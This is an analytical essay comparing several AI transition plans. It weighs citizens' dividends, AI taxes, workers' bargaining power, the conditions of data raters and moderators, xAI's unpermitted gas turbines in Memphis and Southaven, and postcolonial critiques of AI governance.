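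OpenAI also wants higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people, and, according to The Next Web, it proposes taxes on automated labor. These taxes address the federal government's dependence on taxing labor. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, attributes 84 percent of federal revenue to labor, so if AI replaced wage earners, the government would lose most of its income just as more people needed help.

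A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would move little income from the owners of AI to anyone else if no new tax funded it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models such a payment, set as a share of total income with no new revenue to fund it. The model divides after-tax income by one minus that share. If taxes take 30 percent and the share is 10 percent, someone who earns $100 has $70 after tax, which becomes 70/0.9, or about $78, as though the tax rate had dropped to 22 percent. The owners of capital and AI get this increase along with everyone else.

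For people who lose their jobs, OpenAI proposes a temporary expansion of the safety net that would begin automatically, and benefits that workers keep when they change employers. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, from the think tank Searchlight Institute, welcomes the general idea but objects to a passage about "industry-specific displacement". It compares the passage to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-closed American program for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Few workers could easily prove that they had lost their jobs because of AI rather than a weak quarter or a new manager.

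OpenAI wants employers to test a 32-hour week, which The Decoder reports would involve no loss of pay. If hourly productivity stayed the same, a firm that cut its week from 40 hours to 32 would need 25 percent more people to do the same work, so a shorter week could keep people in jobs as AI takes over tasks. If AI raised hourly productivity by 25 percent, the firm could instead maintain its output with the same staff.

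The other idea is to give workers a formal say in how employers use AI. In Germany, an elected works council can block software that monitors employees until it reaches an agreement with the employer or an arbitration board decides. In the United States, where about one worker in ten belongs to a union, a formal say could mean much less, such as a committee whose advice managers can ignore. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the US Senate, said that OpenAI's language on worker voice resembled a report by UNESCO or the OECD. She thought the ideas were right but saw a gap between naming solutions and "building real mechanisms to achieve them".

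The AI Futures Project goes much further on income. In its scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, compared with nearly half today. The United States and China limit total computing power and make companies buy permits to use it. As AI takes over more of the work, companies pay more for permits. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, which summarizes the plan's economics, this system captures a large share of the surplus from AI. The American government then distributes most of the revenue from computing and robot permits to all American adults as a citizens' dividend.

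Published accounts of its size differ. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices, while Benzinga gives $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million in 2035. Even $25,000 a year for each of today's adults would cost about $6.6 trillion a year, or roughly nine tenths of the present federal budget. The payments are affordable in the scenario because the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33.

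In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute calls it fruitless to debate an unaffordable entitlement for a "labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He cites an American unemployment rate of 4.3 percent and expects people to move into other jobs as machines take over some tasks. If he is right, the dividend is unaffordable, but workers keep their jobs and can still strike. The labor objection therefore matters most if the planners' forecasts are correct.

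### What the other four plans say about work

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rapid automation as a threat to political stability. They discuss taxing AI services and returning the money to the public. They also raise the possibility of giving individuals control over a share of computing power, which they could use or rent out. Black Enterprise's *Here's How Tech Leaders Envision The World After AI Wipes Out Millions* (2026) describes a similar idea, "basic compute", as a possible public utility. Unlike a cash payment, control over computing power would give people something to withhold.

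MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about employment than about what happens when rulers no longer need people. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate, and AI could do the work of all three. Labor advocates have the same worry at the scale of a workplace or an industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want the wealth from an intelligence explosion to be widely shared, but their paper is mainly a list of problems to prepare for and doesn't include a design for a system of payments.

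Scher and colleagues count unemployment among the risks of AI. The halt they propose would affect jobs mainly by preventing the training of more capable models, but people could still lose work to existing ones. The three steps in Amodei's essay concern the inspection and pace of AI development. In a separate policy paper, his company, Anthropic, warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labor and says the central challenge is making sure the gains are widely shared.

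### The argument from bargaining power

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright divided workers' power into two kinds. Associational power comes from organizing, as in unions and parties. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economy, because production stops when they stop working. People who live on a dividend can still organize, but they have little or no structural power.

Recent strikes show that workers have much less bargaining power once their employer has decided it can do without them. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days and won pay rises of 62 percent over six years, and early in 2025 they also won limits on automation. Ports couldn't run without them. Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* recounts that TikTok's moderators in Germany struck in July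 2025 because they feared that AI was replacing them. Their union asked mainly for severance pay and longer notice.

Governments have a similar reason to care about workers, since their revenue comes largely from taxes on wages. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It compares a government funded by AI with oil states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela. Because such governments don't depend on their citizens' labor for revenue, the paper argues, they lose the incentive to look after them. It calls on legislators to pass the tax before that incentive disappears.

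The comparison is useful, but the paper claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi rulers have spent heavily on their citizens without letting them choose the government. In early 2011, as protests overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new benefits and his interior ministry banned demonstrations. Saudis gained an income but no say in government, which is closer to what labor critics fear than poverty is. Norway, by contrast, had free elections and strong unions before it found oil, and it has kept both. Whether people gain power as well as an income may depend on the institutions they have when the money starts to arrive.

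The paper's remedy, a tax on tokens, would secure revenue for the state but make the state depend on AI companies instead of workers, which is the condition the paper warns about. Plan A's permit fees would do the same on a much larger scale. Adopting either measure early would not guarantee that a later government kept paying the public.

### What unions and labor scholars want

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published what it calls a "workers first" program on AI in October 2025. The federation calls first for stronger rights to organize and bargain collectively, and also for limits on harmful uses of AI at work, more transparency, and a place for workers in AI research and development. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, wants employers to negotiate over AI and the software that assigns and monitors work. In April 2025 it launched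 an alliance of unions for content moderators, who are among the data workers AI companies rely on.

Neither the AFL-CIO nor UNI was responding to a transition plan. The AFL-CIO published its program six months before OpenAI's paper and nine months before Plan A, and UNI's campaigns concern present contracts and working conditions, so it would be unfair to quote either as a verdict on the citizens' dividend. Their demands do show what OpenAI's formal say for workers would have to include before unions considered it a form of power. Workers who are only consulted can object, but they can't refuse an employer's terms and call a strike as a union can.

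The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson provide much of the historical case in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialization, and that wages and conditions improved after workers organized, won the vote and took up new tasks that machines had created. They dislike basic income as an answer to automation because adopting it would mean accepting the technology elite's view that a talented few should produce the wealth and support everyone else. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written with David Autor, they want developers to build tools that extend what workers can do and create new kinds of work. Both works predate OpenAI's paper and Plan A, so they too concern automation in general.

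Representative Greg Casar of Texas makes a political version of this argument in The American Prospect. He wants to tax companies that profit from laying people off, to slow job losses and pay for a jobs program. Like Acemoglu and Johnson, he assumes that government can keep people in useful work. The AI Futures Project would reply that a system better than people at nearly every task will soon be better at the new tasks too. This disagreement is about facts, and how much a jobs program could achieve depends on who is right. If AI improves slowly, a program might protect workers' leverage for decades, but in Plan A's scenario it would have to employ everyone who lost a job, about 40 percent of all Americans, to do work that machines do better.

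Feliz, Searchlight Institute's writers, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment responded directly to OpenAI. Leicht, whom Goldman quotes, called the proposals heavy political lifts that would not simply emerge by themselves. His remark applies to the proposals on income as well as those on worker voice. Someone has to force a tax on AI companies through a legislature, and that will be easier while millions of workers can still strike.

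Two economists at Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), also separate income from power. Their paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluates eleven policies by their effects on agency and democratic empowerment as well as on welfare.

### One dividend, two countries

An example with invented numbers shows why the form of a payment matters. Budgetland and Shareland each have 10 million adults, of whom 800,000 have jobs. Every adult in both countries receives $30,000 a year from AI, a total of $300 billion. In Budgetland, the legislature approves the money each year. In Shareland, each adult owns shares in the companies that run the AI, which pay the same amount. Each government then decides to cut the payment by 20 percent, which takes $6,000 a year from every adult and gives the government $60 billion.

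| | Budgetland | Shareland |
|---|---|---|
| **How the government makes the cut** | The legislature votes $240 billion instead of $300 billion | The legislature taxes the dividends at 20 percent, or seizes a fifth of the shares |
| **What courts can do** | Very little, because nobody has a right to more than this year's vote | Very little about a tax, but they may order compensation for seized shares |
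| **What people can do with what they own** | Nothing, because they own no part of the source | Sell their shares, borrow against them, or vote at company meetings if the shares carry votes |
| **What voters can do** | Remove the government at the next election | Remove the government at the next election |

Before automation, each country had 6 million workers, who each produced $400 worth of goods and services a day. A general strike would have cost the economy $2.4 billion a day, so after 25 days the losses would have equaled the $60 billion that the government hoped to gain. If the 800,000 people who still work each produce as much as before, a strike by all of them would cost $320 million a day and take about 188 days to do the same damage. A few of them, such as the technicians who keep the data centers running, might have much more power than that, but they would have to risk their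 own jobs for everyone else's dividend.

Shareland's citizens are only somewhat better protected. If the government uses a tax, they lose the same $6,000. They can't avoid the loss by selling, because buyers will pay less for shares that produce less income. At a 5 percent return, shares worth $600,000 before the tax would sell for $480,000 after it. Their main advantage is that the tax also affects every rich investor who owns the same shares, which gives them powerful allies. But they also face a risk that Budgetland's citizens don't, because a company can lower its dividend without voters' approval.

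People may not keep shares that they can sell. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to investors because they needed money at once. A government could forbid sales, but then people couldn't sell their shares for cash in an emergency.

Alaska resembles Budgetland. Since 1982, it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, with the amount set by a formula in state law. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the ordinary budget. Voters then elected a governor who had promised to restore full payments. Legislators still don't routinely follow the formula, and they set the 2025 dividend at $1,000. Alaskans had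 the vote, jobs and a constitutional provision, but the provision protected the fund's principal, not the dividend.

### Votes, guarantees and ownership

The simplest reply to the labor objection is that people don't need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI agents, responds this way to fears that AI will gradually take power from people. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

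Retired Americans are the best evidence that people can protect an income through politics. Few of them can strike, and they have no property right in their pensions, since the Supreme Court held in 1960 that Congress may change the benefits. Yet they have defended Social Security so well that politicians rarely propose cutting it. Congress doesn't have to renew the program each year, so a cut requires a new law, and older people vote in large numbers. A dividend that almost everyone receives might have even more defenders.

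However, retirees live among workers who pay for the pensions and expect to claim one themselves, and the government needs those workers. People who live on a dividend would have no such allies if nearly everyone had stopped working. Votes protect them only while officials obey election results. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a ruler whose soldiers and administrators are machines. Such a ruler could ignore an election without fearing that anyone would refuse an order. Votes are therefore a good defense against the 20 percent cut, but they would do little to stop such a ruler from ending democracy.

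The AI Futures Project's plan relies heavily on politics working well. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the political will for the plan's reforms comes from AI advisers so reliable that voters and politicians trust their forecasts. These advisers could warn citizens that a government was about to cheat them, but couldn't force it to stop. After about 2040, trusted AIs would control matters such as nuclear weapons and block coups, while people still made everyday policy. A cut to the dividend would presumably count as everyday policy, so the AIs would allow it.

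One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it also neglected the likelihood that the American government would take over the AI companies. A takeover would make the dividend more fragile, because a single government would own the source of the money and decide who receives it. The plan would counter concentrated power by letting many companies in many countries reach the same level of AI. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI would then be an ordinary, regulated commodity, and that no giant company could use it to manipulate elections. Even so, a fairly elected legislature could still cut the dividend.

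A constitutional guarantee could protect the dividend, but it would have to fix the payment itself, for example as a share of permit fees, because Alaska's experience shows that protecting the fund isn't enough. An American amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, which makes it hard to pass and equally hard to repeal. No published account of Plan A's dividend mentions such a guarantee. This omission is a serious weakness by the AI Futures Project's own standards, because the group names an irreversible concentration of power as one of the two disasters it wants to prevent.

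OpenAI comes closest to offering ownership. But a public fund might resemble either Shareland or Budgetland, depending on whether each citizen owns units that a legislature can't reassign and on who casts the fund's shareholder votes. Nicastro distrusts the government as an investor and cites the $1.48 trillion debt of state and local pension plans. His argument is libertarian, but it raises the question of who controls the fund, which unions would also ask. The same question applies to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, described in Black Enterprise, for public stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies.

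*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for broad ownership of assets and points to retirement accounts as a model. Americans can own such accounts individually but have mostly built them up from wages, so someone who never has a job would need a grant of assets to start with.

The share of computing power that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss would do the most to replace the strike, if individuals really controlled it. Suppose half the citizens of Budgetland could switch off their part of the country's AI. The government would have to bargain with them, as it once did with workers. But this would require the government to give up its ability to override them, which a state that feared sabotage by foreign rivals would be reluctant to do. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how individuals would keep control in an emergency.

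### Would a slower transition keep workers strong?

The AI Futures Project could also answer that slowing AI down preserves workers' leverage, because people keep their jobs for longer and can use the time to win guarantees. But Plan A's slowdown would give them only seven or eight years after the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, and perhaps four after the dividend begins in 2032 or 2033. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

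Those four years could be valuable. Wright compared a basic income to an inexhaustible strike fund, because workers who can live without their wages can strike for as long as they like. The dividend would therefore increase workers' bargaining power while most people still had jobs. A union movement that understood this would use the early payments to demand a constitutional guarantee, since its members might never have so much leverage again.

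But Kokotajlo's preferred order of automation would work against them. In the same podcast interview, he said the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, instead of starting with AI research. He wants the public to understand and use advanced AI before anyone has a huge lead. Under that order, accountants, drivers and nurses would lose the power to strike before AI researchers did, so the last people with leverage would be employees of the companies the public most needed to restrain.

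Scher and colleagues' plan would preserve the most leverage for workers of the six, although it was designed for another purpose. A halt of several decades would leave people in every job that today's models can't do. It wouldn't protect everyone, since Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its present level would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. It would also leave open who owns AI once the halt ends, but workers could bargain over that in the meantime, with far more labor to withhold than they would have in 2036 under Plan A.

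## Do the plans count the labor, land and power that AI already uses?

A citizens' dividend would compensate people for work that AI takes over. Labor and environmental advocates also ask what AI companies owe the people AI already depends on, such as the workers who rate a chatbot's answers and the families who live beside the power plants that run it. Most of these advocates weren't responding to a transition plan. Researchers of data work mainly criticize platforms and contractors, and one of the best-documented disputes over a data center involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which wrote none of the six plans. Their evidence is still relevant because most of the plans assume that companies will keep training and running large models.

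### How data workers shape a model

A newly trained language model can continue a passage of text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, described what became the standard remedy. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and through Scale AI. The contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that raters were likely to prefer. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores.

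A few dozen people therefore had a large influence on how the model behaved. The researchers acknowledged that it had learned the preferences of its raters and of the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, rather than those of humanity. In a small survey of the raters, more came from the Philippines and from Bangladesh than from the United States.

Other data workers label descriptions of violence and abuse to train filters that block them. Specialists such as doctors and programmers write difficult problems and the grading criteria that developers train models to meet. Developers rarely employ these people directly. They buy the work from suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Sama, which hire employees or freelancers in many countries. A rater may not know which model she is helping to train.

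### What data workers report

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, data workers investigate their own workplaces. About 15 workers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, published the first results as essays, films and podcasts. One of them, Fasica Gebrekidan, had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. She reported that the work had damaged her colleagues' mental health and that some had become dependent on drugs. Outsiders might otherwise never hear such testimony, because many workers have signed nondisclosure agreements. But the workers chose their own questions and often interviewed people they knew, so the inquiry can't show how common these experiences are or what data workers earn on average.

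More than 180 former Facebook moderators sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in 2023. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 who volunteered and found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder in about four fifths of them, the Guardian reported in December 2024. The rate among all moderators may be lower, since these were volunteers seeking damages. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed in September 2024 and let the case proceed, without deciding who was at fault.

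Sama also worked for OpenAI. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Sama had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label passages about subjects such as child abuse, torture and murder. OpenAI used the labeled passages to build a filter for ChatGPT. Its contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered supervisors, buildings and other costs.

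For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), Rahman and Sultana did eight months of fieldwork with online freelancers in Bangladesh between May 2024 and August 2025. They interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom labeled data, and spent almost 60 hours observing classes at training centers. Many participants considered the work prestigious. An experienced freelancer the researchers call Habib supports his family by freelancing and teaching others. Another participant, Abdullah, left a shop job that paid $100 a month to do data entry, labeling and design. He has no computer, so he rents a desk at a training center and works there for up to eight hours a day. He still needs a part-time job at a fuel station, which pays $90 a month.

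Participants told Rahman and Sultana that clients pay less once they learn where a worker lives. One said that a client might offer $10 in Bangladesh for a job worth $50 elsewhere. Another posed as an American by using a friend's computer in the United States, and earned far more. The major platforms took 20 percent of each payment, and twelve participants said that automated systems had penalized or banned them without an adequate explanation. These are individual examples rather than a wage survey, and many of the participants design logos or build websites, so their complaints are partly about freelancing in general. The study is better evidence of how little power such workers have when a client or platform treats them unfairly.

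### How the work has changed

Developers have found ways to use fewer ordinary raters. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers described a method in which a model, instead of a person, chooses between answers by comparing them against written principles. They used it to make answers less harmful, but still relied on human raters to judge helpfulness. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and said it would hire ten times as many specialists. One of the Bangladeshi freelancers told Rahman and Sultana that clients were replacing people like her with automated tools.

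Experts earn much more. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI, said in October 2025 that its more than 30,000 contractors earned over $85 an hour on average. That is more than forty times what Sama paid its workers in Kenya, although the work, the place and the year all differ. Critics who describe every data worker in 2026 as a moderator on $2 an hour are out of date. But moderators may be worse off under the newer arrangement. They have less bargaining power if a model can do their job, and the remaining work may be reviewing the material that a company least wants its own employees to see.

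AI-generated feedback still requires people to write the principles, check whether the model applies them as intended, and judge the cases it gets wrong. Fewer people may do this work, but each could have more influence over the result.

### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI announced in June 2024 that it would build the world's largest supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, the company soon began installing gas turbines there without an air permit. Photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

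xAI had applied to run 15 turbines permanently. Hundreds of people attended a hearing in April, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. In June, lawyers for the NAACP, the oldest civil rights organization in the United States, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI removed the turbines that had no permit. The county health department approved the other 15 in July, with equipment that limits nitrogen oxides, the Tri-State Defender reported. Opponents appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal, which SELC says it considered moot.

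How much the turbines worsened the air in Memphis is uncertain. City officials said in June 2025 that independent tests had found no dangerous levels of pollutants in three areas near the site, according to Tennessee Lookout (2025). SELC's lawyers objected that the tests hadn't measured ozone, which forms from nitrogen oxides and had exceeded federal limits in the Memphis area for two years. They also cite a study that used NASA data and found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. A rise of that size could have other causes, so it is weak evidence on its own.

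xAI put the turbines for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no permit because each stood on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The records in SELC's timeline and *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) show that the number of turbines without a permit then grew.

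| Date | Turbines without a permit | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | The state had already called such turbines exempt |
| December 2025 | 27 | No permit was in place |
| January 2026 | 27 | The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even temporary turbines need permits |
| March 2026 | 33 | The state approved 41 permanent turbines, three weeks after a hearing at which nobody supported them |
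| May 2026 | 46 | The state said xAI didn't have to report each addition |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state ordered xAI to retire them all by July 2027 |

The NAACP sued in April 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that could emit 250 tons counts as a major source of pollution and must install the best available controls. The estimate assumes heavy use, and no court has yet ruled on what the turbines emit. Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines stand half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of people live, work or study nearby, and a much larger share of them are Black than in the country as a whole. One NAACP member, a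 nurse who lives less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and so did the federal government. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* recounts that the Justice Department called the suit a threat to national security because the armed forces use a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for intelligence and targeting. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that these concerns weren't relevant to the case. On October 30 she rejected the claim that turbines on trailers are mobile sources exempt from permits, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. At the end of November the government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

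xAI says it is removing the temporary turbines quickly as it builds a permanent plant, and that it has invested in pollution controls and sound walls. But residents waited a long time for protection. The NAACP asked in May for an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued, and the court still hadn't ruled on that request by October 30, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. If the NAACP wins, xAI could owe up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasted a year. A company in a race to build the largest supercomputer might accept that as the price of starting early.

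### Electricity and who pays for it

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. These figures also include the many data centers that store files or run websites. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If it ran at that level all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, or 2 percent of what all data centers used in 2024.

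A small share of the world's electricity can still be a large share of a region's, and other customers there may have to pay for new power plants. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data center and wants to add seven more. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that state regulators voted 4–1 in December 2025 to let utilities skip a rule meant to make them seek the cheapest option for customers. The dissenting commissioner said that he and his colleagues received the text of the change minutes before the vote. Three citizens' groups have sued, and an expert witness told regulators that the change exposed existing customers to unreasonably high financial risks. Depending on Meta's contract with Entergy, those customers might have to help pay for the plants if Meta needs less power than it expects.

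### What the plans would do for data workers

OpenAI's proposal to give workers a formal say in how employers use AI would help data workers only if it covered them. Raters in Dhaka are usually freelancers, and an American law on workplace consultation wouldn't cover them. But because OpenAI buys ratings, it could require its suppliers to pay a minimum rate, protect moderators' health and let workers organize, even without a new law.

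Amodei's embedded evaluators could examine how a company treats and instructs its raters if they also had access to its suppliers. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would prevent the training of more capable models, which would probably reduce demand for data work. That would spare some people from traumatic material, but others would lose their income.

hardlyworking1's summary of Plan A and Salvaggio's critique of OpenAI's paper don't discuss data workers' pay, safety or right to organize, but only the plans' full texts could establish an omission. It is possible, though, to say whether such an omission would matter by the planners' own aims.

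Counting labor would matter for plans that depend on alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the votes of a citizens' assembly. If developers used human raters for this, the raters would have to apply the assembly's decisions to thousands of individual answers, and a rater who misunderstood a decision or rushed could change its effect. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the plan, ran a company that sells such ratings, so the group knew how much depends on the ratings.

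Piecework gives raters a reason to rush, and if they use AI to work faster, a developer that pays for human judgment may get another AI's output instead. A transcriber told Rahman and Sultana that she used YouTube's automatic captions for work that clients expected her to do by hand, which took her less than 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. In a small study in 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL hired workers online to summarize texts and estimated that between a third and nearly half of them used a language model to do it.

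The secrecy imposed on raters is a further problem for Plan A. According to hardlyworking1, Plan A holds that its transparency rules for companies would make it harder to train hidden biases into AI. Raters could help expose such a bias, because a company that used human ratings to make its model favor a politician would have to tell the raters which answers to prefer. But clients pressed six of the participants in Rahman and Sultana's study to sign nondisclosure agreements, and eight faced threats of legal action for showing finished work in their portfolios. Workers under such pressure are unlikely to report a bias to a treaty inspector.

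Planners could reasonably answer criticism of raters' low wages by saying that raters follow written instructions and that a company can check their work without paying them more. Accurate ratings are possible at $2 an hour if supervision is strict enough, so a critic who still objects to that wage is making a moral argument, which labor law or a company's contracts could address without a transition plan. But this doesn't answer criticism of secrecy, because the company that writes the instructions also decides who may see them. A plan that relies on alignment would have a gap if it didn't protect raters who report what they were told to do, even if every rater earned at least $85 an hour.

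### What the plans would do for people near data centers

Most of the plans would require or permit more data centers. Salvaggio objects that underserved communities bear the most direct burdens of the energy construction that OpenAI calls for. Memphis supports his point, but one city can't establish a national pattern. He also criticizes OpenAI's call for less regulation of advanced conductors, power lines that carry more electricity than ordinary ones. These lines are a poor example of a burden on neighbors, because utilities can often install them on existing pylons, which reduces the need for new routes.

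Plan A relies on building more data centers so that researchers have enough computing power to work on alignment. hardlyworking1 reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that more data centers would make a failure of the treaty more dangerous. He thinks building them is worthwhile only if secret AI projects are a serious danger, inspectors can verify what is in the data centers, and the two governments can reliably destroy the chips if the treaty collapses. These conditions concern the safety of the treaty, not pollution or electricity bills. But Plan A accepts that hosts deserve something in return, since the countries where the United States and China put new data centers receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy.

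Paying a country doesn't ensure that the people beside a power plant receive anything. In August 2025, Memphis's council tried a more direct method by setting aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's sites. Even that wouldn't help people in Southaven, who live near the turbines for Colossus 2 but in another state. Compensating people also doesn't mean they consented, and those who opposed the permits at the two hearings had no power to refuse them.

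Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting large data centers far from cities, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. This would also keep the pollution away from most people, but anyone still living nearby would be next to a potential target. A government that adopted this proposal would have a strong reason to ask for those residents' agreement first.

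The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might help Southaven more than any payment would, because a ban on larger training runs would remove one of the main reasons to build sites like Colossus 2. It wouldn't close existing sites, since people could keep using today's models.

A planner could fairly say that air permits and electricity rates belong to ordinary planning law. In Judge Brown's view, existing US law already covered the Southaven turbines, but regulators didn't apply it. It isn't clear that an AI treaty would make a Mississippi state agency more diligent. This answer seems sufficient for MacAskill and Moorhouse, who don't propose a building program.

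It is less convincing for Plan A, because local opposition can slow construction. In its first report, in 2025, the research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay, most of them delayed. In Southaven, opponents didn't prevent construction, but their lawsuit could still force xAI to shut turbines down. Plan A allows only a few years to build data centers and use them for alignment research, so long disputes with neighbors would threaten its central aim.

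The plans could also make it harder for people who live near data centers to enforce pollution laws. The Justice Department has already tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit on national security grounds. A government that relied on a network of data centers for humanity's survival would have a much stronger case, and judges might find it hard to reject. Plan A could guard against this by stating that the data centers it calls for must meet the same pollution laws as any other plant, and that residents keep the right to sue.

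## Would the plans repeat colonial relations?

The families in Southaven can vote in Mississippi, and the NAACP could take xAI to an American court. People in most other countries would have no such influence over a transition plan that the United States and China negotiated between themselves. Postcolonial scholars study arrangements in which distant governments and companies decide how other people live and what they receive in return. The theorists discussed here weren't responding to any of the six plans, so a reader has to apply their ideas to the plans one provision at a time.

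### What the theorists mean by colonialism

Writers on AI use "colonialism" for a historical fact, for a structure that continues today, and for an analogy. The historical fact is that states such as Britain, Spain and Japan ruled other peoples and took their land and labor. Writers who describe a continuing structure claim that trade, institutions and ideas from that period still give some countries power over others. Writers who draw an analogy claim only that AI companies resemble empires in some ways. A list of resemblances is enough to support an analogy, but those who claim that a structure continues have to show how the old relations produced the new ones.

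In *The Costs of Connection*, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias say that data colonialism is a new stage of colonialism, not a metaphor. They see four features of historical colonialism in the way companies collect data: the taking of resources, the unequal relations that make the taking possible, a lopsided division of the profits, and an ideology that makes all this look natural. They compare the terms of service that internet users accept without reading to the Requerimiento of 1513, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud, in Spanish, to people who couldn't understand it, before taking their land. They admit that data collection lacks the violence of conquest but say it serves the same purpose. In their view, data colonialism affects people in rich countries too, and its two centers are the United States and China.

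In *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac borrow the idea of coloniality from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used it for relations of power that survived after colonies became independent. They look for these relations in biased automated decisions, low-paid data work, and rules that rich countries write for everyone. They also discuss companies that test products where the law protects people least, such as Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out election tools in Nigeria and Kenya.

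In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Png considers who writes the rules. She warns of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from the Global South (usually meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) while the harms those people object to continue. Png wants people there to interpret AI's risks in light of their own history and propose their own institutions, rather than only comment on other people's drafts.

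Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, also describes colonialism as a continuing structure. In *The New Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that AI depends on a world economy that colonialism shaped and is widening the gap between rich and poor countries. The journalist Karen Hao claims less. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, she calls "empire" the only metaphor she has found that captures the leading AI companies. She says they resemble empires because they claim resources that aren't theirs, exploit labor, dominate research, and tell the public that a good empire has to beat an evil one, though they aren't violent as the old empires were.

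These theories suggest four tests of a transition plan.

| A plan looks colonial if it | Who supplies the test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Takes resources without consent | Couldry and Mejias, Hao | Whose data and land the plan uses, and whether they could refuse |
| Decides for others | Png | Who negotiates, who votes and who can leave |
| Denies others the technology | Adams | Who may own chips and run models |
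| Imposes one account of intelligence and progress | Mohamed and colleagues | Whose values the AI would follow |

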